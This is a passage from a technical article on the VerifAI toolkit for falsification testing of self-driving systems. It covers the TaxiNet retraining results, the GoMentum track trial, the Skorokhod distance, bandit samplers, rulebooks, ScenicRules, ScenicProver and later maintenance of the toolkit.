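The third network rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centre line there. It did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues call its 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, but note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

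The researchers wrote the third network's program by hand, but they also showed that the cross-entropy sampler could find the difficult places automatically. They ran it for about 1,200 simulations on the network trained with random scenes. Each 200-metre stretch of runway started with a probability of 10%. By the end, the sampler favoured the three stretches where the network performed worst, with about 79% for the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 metres, 16% for the one before it and 5% for the first 200 metres. Everything else had about 1% in total.

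### When added failures did not help

The researchers then tried what the group had done in 2018, which was to add pictures of failures to an existing training set. They took the network trained on random scenes, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% and trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The appendix of the study's full version compares three kinds of added picture:

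- With more pictures from the general program, 85% of runs met the requirement.
- With pictures from the failure distribution that the cross-entropy sampler had learned, 82% did, the same as before the extra training.
- With pictures of the intersection, only 73% did.

In the 2018 experiment, counterexamples worked clearly better than standard augmentation, but Dreossi and colleagues did not compare them with an equal number of new general pictures. The TaxiNet researchers made that comparison and found that counterexamples had no advantage.

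The two studies also measured success differently. The 2018 comparison scored the networks on counterexamples, the same kind of picture the researchers had added. The TaxiNet figures cover the whole scenario, so a network that improves at the intersection but gets worse elsewhere can score worse overall. A network need not get worse elsewhere, since the 2018 detector remained accurate on ordinary pictures, although it already handled those almost perfectly.

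The cross-entropy pictures may have helped so little because they lacked variety. Counterexamples from this sampler also improved recall the least in 2018. Most of the cross-entropy pictures also showed the intersection, where the runway markings are hidden, and more pictures may not help much if they lack the information a network needs.

But an excess of intersection pictures cannot fully explain the fall to 73%. After the enlargement, about a quarter of the training pictures showed the stretch from 1,350 to 1,550 metres, but the same was true of the third network in the table, which reached 86%. The main difference is that the researchers trained the third network from scratch, while the other had already learned from general pictures before they added the new ones. Chance in training may also have played a part. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that adding failures always works,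 but three networks are too few to show when it does. Fremont and colleagues conclude only that they could not do better by adding failures than by generating a larger training set from scratch.

### A real car at GoMentum Station

The TaxiNet study took place entirely in simulation. The second trial tested whether failures found in a simulator also occur with a real vehicle. VerifAI's documentation lists the resulting paper, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* by Fremont, Kim and colleagues, as one of the toolkit's industrial case studies.

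The car was a Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The track was GoMentum Station, a test facility in Concord, California. The researchers first built a digital copy of the site in LGSVL, a photorealistic driving simulator from LG Electronics. Three of the paper's ten authors had also worked on the simulator. The team used Scenic's interface to LGSVL, which supports scenarios with moving cars and pedestrians.

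Repeating the trial today would be difficult. LG stopped developing the simulator on January 1, 2022. The last version needs an LG web service to download maps and launch simulations, and LG promised to make a reasonable effort to keep that service running, but only until mid-2022.

In the scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car and hesitates partway. Three parameters set how long the pedestrian waits before crossing, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. On the track, a dummy on a moving platform stood in for the pedestrian, and the team translated the three values into commands for the equipment that moved it.

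The researchers ran 1,294 simulations, of which about 2% were unsafe. From these they chose seven tests, some safe in simulation and some unsafe, and carried out 23 runs on the track.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

In one of the five unsafe runs that the simulation had predicted, the car hit the dummy.

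These results support using simulation to choose track tests. If the real car also failed in 2% of situations, 23 randomly chosen runs would have a 63% chance of producing no failures. The team concentrated on situations that looked dangerous in simulation and saw six unsafe runs. If the runs were independent, a split as uneven as the one in the table would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

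The sample is too small to say how reliable the predictions are. Of 8 predicted failures, 5 were confirmed, so the true share could be from about 25% to 91%. For the predictions of safety, the range is about 68% to almost 100%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the 23 runs covered only seven situations, all variations of one scenario with one car.

In three of the trial's runs, the simulator showed a failure that did not occur in reality, and in one it missed a real failure. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error a false alarm and warns that the second gives false confidence. False confidence can leave a dangerous fault in the car, whereas a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

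The team traced Apollo's unsafe behaviour to its perception of the pedestrian, its prediction of where the pedestrian would go, and its planning of the car's path. So a better pedestrian detector alone would not have made the car safe. TaxiNet was easier to diagnose because all of its failures came from a single network.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and track

Because two runs can both be safe and still differ greatly, the researchers also compared the car's paths in simulation and on the track, using a measure called the Skorokhod distance.

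Comparing two runs by the distance between the cars at each moment can exaggerate how much the runs differ. If two cars perform the same manoeuvre at 10 metres per second, but one starts a second later, they may be 10 metres apart at any given moment even though they behave in almost the same way.

The Skorokhod distance avoids this problem by allowing one timeline to stretch and shrink, as long as events stay in the same order. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, define it in three steps:

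1. Choose a way of stretching one run's timeline, and note the largest shift in time that it causes.
2. Compare the two runs after the stretching, and note the largest remaining difference in their values, such as position.
3. Take the larger of the two numbers. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest result that any stretching can achieve.

For the two cars above, a shift of one second makes the runs match exactly, so the distance is at most 1. The distance combines seconds with metres, and users can weight time and position differently, so the distance alone is not enough to tell whether the timing or the position was off.

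Deshmukh and colleagues also proved a theorem that connects this distance to formal specifications. If one run satisfies a formula, any run close to it satisfies a relaxed version, and the formula must be relaxed more as the distance grows. In principle, engineers could use this to transfer a result from simulation to the road. If every real run were within 0.5 of its simulated counterpart, a large safety margin in simulation would ensure a smaller one in reality.

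At GoMentum, the distances between simulated and real runs were about 5 to 11, which is far too large for such an argument. Suppose a simulated car always stays 4 metres from the pedestrian, and seconds and metres have equal weight. At a distance of 5, the relaxed requirement would allow a collision. The researchers therefore concluded that simulation could not yet support guarantees about the real car.

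The gap probably had several causes. A simulated car may brake and accelerate differently from the real one, simulated sensors produce cleaner or otherwise different data, and a small delay in the dummy's start or in Apollo's reaction can change the rest of the run. Small differences in calculation can matter too. Deshmukh and colleagues found that changing only the numerical method used to solve a model's equations could alter the results enough to break a requirement on how quickly the system settles.

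Later research has tried to separate these causes. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four ways of testing the same small-scale vehicle: pure simulation, a real vehicle in a simulated world, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real tests. It identified conditions under which failures did not carry over between kinds of test and traced them to differences in the vehicle's movement, perception or behaviour. The tests took place indoors, though, and results from a small vehicle may not apply to a full-sized car.

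The problem remained open in 2026. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* reported that simulation results do not always transfer reliably to real vehicles, and that a simulator adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 76% tried to reduce it. Only 61 of them reported more than one type of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. Even those measurements do not establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test's result.

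## Extensions, later uses and upkeep, 2021 to 2026

VerifAI originally ran one simulation at a time and guided its search with a single score. These limits matter for self-driving cars because realistic simulations are slow and a car has to meet many requirements at once. In 2021, Viswanadha and colleagues addressed both limits and connected the toolkit to a newer version of Scenic, in which other road users can react to the car under test.

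### Parallel runs and agents that react

The parallel version runs several copies of the simulator at once, five by default, and uses a Python library called Ray to distribute the tests among them. All the results go into one error table. To use the parallel version, a programmer replaces the ordinary falsifier in the code with a parallel one.

In the newer version of Scenic, a program can give each agent a behaviour that determines its next action based on the current state of the simulation. In one of the 2021 scenarios, the car under test changes lanes to overtake, but the car ahead speeds up and prevents it from returning to its lane. To support such scenarios, VerifAI and the simulator now exchange data throughout a run.

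Viswanadha and colleagues tested the new version on seven scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The scenarios were modelled on a US government list of typical pre-crash situations, and each was searched for 30 minutes. With five processes, VerifAI completed between 2.7 and 5.0 times as many tests as with one, averaging 3.9. The speedup varied partly because Scenic ends a run early when certain conditions occur.

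With more tests, the researchers could also estimate more precisely how often a random scene leads to a failure. The 95% confidence interval shrank to between 44% and 61% of its former width, about as expected for this many extra tests. The width measures the precision of the estimated failure rate, not how much of the search space the tests reached, although the researchers describe the narrower interval as doubling the coverage of that space.

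The failures are hard to interpret. The requirement was that the centres of the cars stay at least 5 metres apart, which the researchers treat as roughly equivalent to avoiding collisions and near-collisions. But the centres of two cars side by side in lanes 3.5 metres wide are closer than that, so safe overtaking could count as a failure.

### Ranking several requirements

A self-driving car should avoid collisions and obey traffic rules, but avoiding collisions matters more. VerifAI expresses such priorities with rulebooks, which Censi and others proposed in 2019. A rulebook is a set of objectives with a partial order, so it can rank some pairs and leave others unranked.

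Suppose avoiding collisions outranks both staying in lane and obeying the speed limit, and neither of those two outranks the other. A test that ends in a collision is a worse failure than one in which the car only leaves its lane and speeds. If one test violates only the lane rule and another only the speed limit, neither is worse, and VerifAI keeps both. In general, one test is at least as bad as another if, for every objective on which it does better, it does worse on a more important one.

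In the code, the user writes the ranking as a graph with arrows from more important objectives to less important ones. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* gives an example with five objectives, each requiring a distance of 5 metres from a different vehicle.

### The bandit sampler

Viswanadha and colleagues also added a sampler that balances cross-entropy's focus on known failures against the variety of Halton sampling. They took the idea from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide plays between trying new machines and using the best one so far.

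The sampler uses the same kind of buckets as cross-entropy sampling, treats each one as a slot machine and gives it the score

`Q = μ + √(2 ln t / T)`

where μ is the share of tests from that bucket that produced counterexamples, T is the number of times the sampler has used the bucket, and t is the number of tests so far. The second term is large for buckets that the sampler has rarely tried. After 100 tests, a bucket with 10 counterexamples in 40 tries scores 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. A bucket with no counterexamples in 5 tries scores 1.36, so the sampler tries it next. If that bucket had failed to produce a counterexample in 50 tries, its score would be only 0.43.

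With several objectives, the sampler works as follows:

1. It tries every bucket once, so that T is never zero.
2. For each feature, it picks the bucket with the largest Q, breaking ties at random, and draws a random value from that bucket.
3. After the simulation, it notes which objectives the run violated.
4. If no combination of violations on record is worse than the new one, it records the new one and deletes any that the new one outranks, together with their counts.
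5. It adds one to the new combination's count for each bucket used in the test.

The paper's description of the method contains two errors. In one sentence, the method picks the smallest score, but the algorithm picks the largest, which is the only choice that favours promising and neglected buckets. The paper also defines μ as a proportion, but the algorithm uses a raw count. With raw counts, the first term would soon outweigh the second and the sampler would stop exploring, so the researchers presumably intended the proportion.

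In the CARLA tests, the bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, though plots show that its tests were more varied than those from cross-entropy. The sampler still scores each feature separately, so it can miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of two features. Viswanadha and colleagues suggested, as future work, looking for features that the sampler should handle together.

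In the rulebook test, the car drove through an intersection with five other vehicles and had to stay at least 5 metres from each. The table shows how many of these five requirements the search made the car violate.

| Ranking of the objectives | One process | Five processes |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 3 | 4 |
| Partial or complete ranking | 4 | 5 |

When the researchers instead combined the requirements into one objective, so that a test counted as a failure only if it violated all five, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures. This is unsurprising, because that sampler adapts only after it finds a failure, whereas the bandit sampler could use tests that violated one or two requirements. The comparison changed both the sampler and the objective, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The benefit of ranking was one additional violated requirement, which could be due to chance.

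### Priorities that change during a run

The right ranking of rules can change over time. A self-driving car approaching a stalled car in its lane should stay on its side of the centre line while it is far away, but cross the line if necessary once it gets close. After passing the stalled car, it no longer needs the rule about avoiding it. *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, a 2024 Berkeley paper by Chang, Xu and colleagues, introduced dynamic rulebooks for such cases. The method divides each simulated run into phases, scores each phase with its own rulebook, and uses a separate sampler for each phase to search for failures.

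They also found a weakness in the 2021 bandit sampler, which discards what it has learned whenever it finds a worse counterexample. Suppose five rules have a strict ranking and the sampler has found a test that violates the lower four. If it then finds one that violates only the top rule, it deletes the earlier result and must find out again how to violate the other four.

The new sampler keeps the results of all tests and gives each violated rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Five strictly ranked rules therefore have weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first test in the example scores 15 and the second 16, so both continue to guide the search. In experiments on driving and on robots working with people, the method found more counterexamples, and more serious ones, than earlier approaches.

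However, the weights also order rules that the rulebook does not rank against each other. If one rule outranks three others and a fifth is unranked, the first has a weight of 8 and the fifth a weight of 1, even though the user never stated which of the two matters more.

### ScenicRules

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) turned these ideas into *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving software. Its 19 formalized objectives include avoiding collisions, staying on the correct side of the road, making progress and keeping passengers comfortable. The researchers took the objectives from five earlier works, including the Berkeley group's 2021 paper on using Scenic and VerifAI in the IEEE AV Test Challenge, a competition on testing autonomous vehicles. The group also used VerifAI in 2021 to test LaneGCN, a neural network that predicts the movements of road users.

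Each objective has a violation score, which, unlike a robustness value, is positive when the car breaks the rule. The score for a collision depends on the kinetic energy involved. For leaving the road, a robustness value based on how much of the car is off the road would stop changing once the whole car was off, so the researchers added a term that grows with the car's distance from the road.

ScenicRules sorts its 19 rules into seven groups and lets the user rank the groups, because 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10^35 ways. For an ambulance on duty, for example, the user could put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road. The researchers compared their default ranking with people's choices between pairs of driving manoeuvres, leaving out progress and comfort because the data did not support them. The ranking agreed with the majority in 80.9% of cases, compared with about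 84% for a typical individual, so it is a reasonable starting point.

The benchmark has 200 ordinary traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from collision reports filed in California. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafted the near-accident programs from summaries of the reports, and people made minor corrections. VerifAI sets some values in the programs, such as how hard the car brakes.

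The researchers tested two driving agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator designed for reinforcement learning. One was a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and the other was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They used VerifAI's interface and a bandit sampler to choose 30 tests per scenario. The table gives the average error value, which is the sum of the weights of the violated rules and ranges from 0 (none violated) to 1 (all violated).

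| Scenarios | Rule-based planner | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The planner did slightly better in ordinary traffic and much worse in near-accidents, possibly because following a given path leaves it little room for evasive action. A few important rules carry most of the weight, so an average of 0.470 does not mean that it broke almost half of the rules.

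Chang and colleagues also report that between 77% and 99% of the tests were counterexamples. A test counts as a counterexample if the agent breaks any rule, including those on comfort and staying in the centre of the lane, so the figure is a poor measure of danger. The finding that one program can expose different kinds of failure is more useful. At an intersection where an oncoming car turned left, the agent failed to yield and crashed in one test and swerved off the road to avoid the car in another. The experiments did not compare the bandit sampler with random sampling, so it is unclear how much the guided search helped.

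### From failures to probabilities

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that falsification tools such as VerifAI search for failures but do not establish how often a system behaves safely. They add that almost all of these tools test the system as a whole, so engineers who retrain a neural network in a car have to test the whole car again. Two of VerifAI's creators, Fremont and Seshia, co-wrote the paper.

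VerifAI can also draw random tests, and Viswanadha and colleagues used evenly spread ones to estimate failure rates. The more important difference is therefore that ScenicProver divides the system into components and gives each one a contract. A contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, such as "if there is no rain or snow, the laser measures distance to within a given error". There are three ways to support a contract:

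- The user can run random simulations, from which ScenicProver calculates a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds.
- The user can supply a proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A valid proof counts as 100%.
- The user can assume the contract, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it, and state a probability and a level of confidence.

ScenicProver then combines the contracts into one for the whole system. If one contract holds in at least 99% of cases and another in at least 96%, both hold in at least 95%, because their failures add up to at most 5%. The confidence levels multiply, so combining two results with 99.9% confidence gives a result with about 99.8% confidence.

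The first case study was an emergency brake that uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate for cars above a certain width, and the laser is guaranteed to be accurate in clear weather. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate too, however wrong the camera is. The researchers proved this in Lean. The proof covered 35% of the scenes, which left 65% to simulate.

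After 8 hours of testing, ScenicProver established with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Without the sensor guarantees, the figure was 91.55%, which the method with guarantees passed within 15 minutes. The time saved by not simulating the 35% of scenes that the guarantees cover explains only part of this speedup. If all scenes take about equally long, skipping these lets the tests cover about 1.5 times as many scenes in the same time, but 8 hours is 32 times as long as 15 minutes. The rest presumably comes from ScenicProver counting every skipped scene as a success.

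The second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, is easier to interpret. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the scenes, so the other 47% could receive about twice as many tests in the same time. The lower limit on safe behaviour rose from 99.61% to 99.81% after 8 hours. This roughly halved the upper limit on failure, from 0.39% to 0.19%, as expected from twice as many tests.

People took a long time to write the Lean proofs for the brake, but the AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. Vin and colleagues did not have to trust Claude Code, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs.

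Both systems were simplified. The camera, which stood in for a machine-learning system, only added a little random noise to the true distance, so the study did not test the method on a real neural network. The probabilities apply only to the simulated world that the Scenic program describes, and only if the sensor guarantees are true.

### Looking for simulated failures in recorded data

Rebuilding a simulated failure on a test track, as the group did at GoMentum, takes a lot of work. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025), Kim, Shanker and colleagues propose searching recordings of real driving for the same situation. Engineers could then run the car's perception software on the recorded sensor data to see whether it makes the same error.

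The search uses labels that describe each moment of a recording, such as the positions of the cars and whether each one is following its lane, turning or stationary. The user writes the failure scenario in Scenic, and the algorithm compares it with the labels:

1. It translates each agent's behaviour into a state machine, a diagram of what the agent can do next under which conditions.
2. It matches the agents in the program with road users of the same type in the recording.
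3. It checks whether the program could have produced the starting scene.
4. It steps through the recording and checks whether each road user did something that the program allows at that moment.
5. If the match fails, it tries another stretch of the recording or another assignment of agents.

For example, a program might describe a car that changes lanes when it comes within a randomly chosen distance, between 1 and 15 metres, of a stationary car. If the recorded car is 10 metres away, both changing lanes and staying in lane are possible, so either counts as a match. A match therefore means the program could have produced the recorded events, not that they were likely.

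Kim and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds a match if and only if one exists in the labels. They tested it on 20 real videos, five for each of four scenarios, and it answered correctly for 16. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, two AI models from 2024 that can interpret video, answered correctly for 12 and 9, but their task was harder because they received the videos without labels and also had to identify the right road users. The algorithm's errors came from wrong labels, such as one that showed a car switching from a left turn to a right turn. The algorithm took 0.06 seconds on average, excluding labelling, but the time grows steeply with the number of agents, and a search with eight agents exceeded the 10-second limit.

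The experiments tested only whether the algorithm finds the right recordings, not whether a failure found in simulation recurs on them. The method also suits testing perception better than testing driving as a whole, because the cars in a recording cannot react if the system under test brakes or turns differently. If the search finds nothing, engineers learn that their data lack the situation, but not whether the failure is real.

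### Releases and maintenance

VerifAI is still maintained. According to PyPI (2026), the main index of Python packages, its latest release came out on May 8, 2026, one day after the latest release of Scenic. Dreossi and colleagues report in the release notes that a beta of version 2.0 added support for Scenic 2.0, and that version 2.1.0 added support for Scenic 3 in June 2023. VerifAI requires Python 3.8 or newer, and its documentation lists Fremont and Kim as contacts for problems.

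VerifAI's examples are more out of date than the toolkit itself. The traffic-cone and Tempe demonstrations from 2019 need the 2018 version of Webots, a commercial product with a 30-day free trial. Later versions of Webots are free, but VerifAI does not support the 2019 version because it ran very slowly on computers without a graphics processor. To use newer versions, users would have to convert the example files. LGSVL, the simulator used in the GoMentum trial, has not been developed since 2022. New users can start more easily with an emergency-braking example that runs in Scenic's own simple simulator, and then try similar experiments in CARLA.

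The publication list in VerifAI's documentation ends with the two industrial trials of 2020, which it still marks "to appear", so it does not show later use. The papers from 2021 to 2026 described here had co-authors at institutions such as Iowa State University, the University of Michigan and Korea University, but Seshia was an author of all of them. They show that the Berkeley group and its partners kept building on VerifAI, but not how many others use it.
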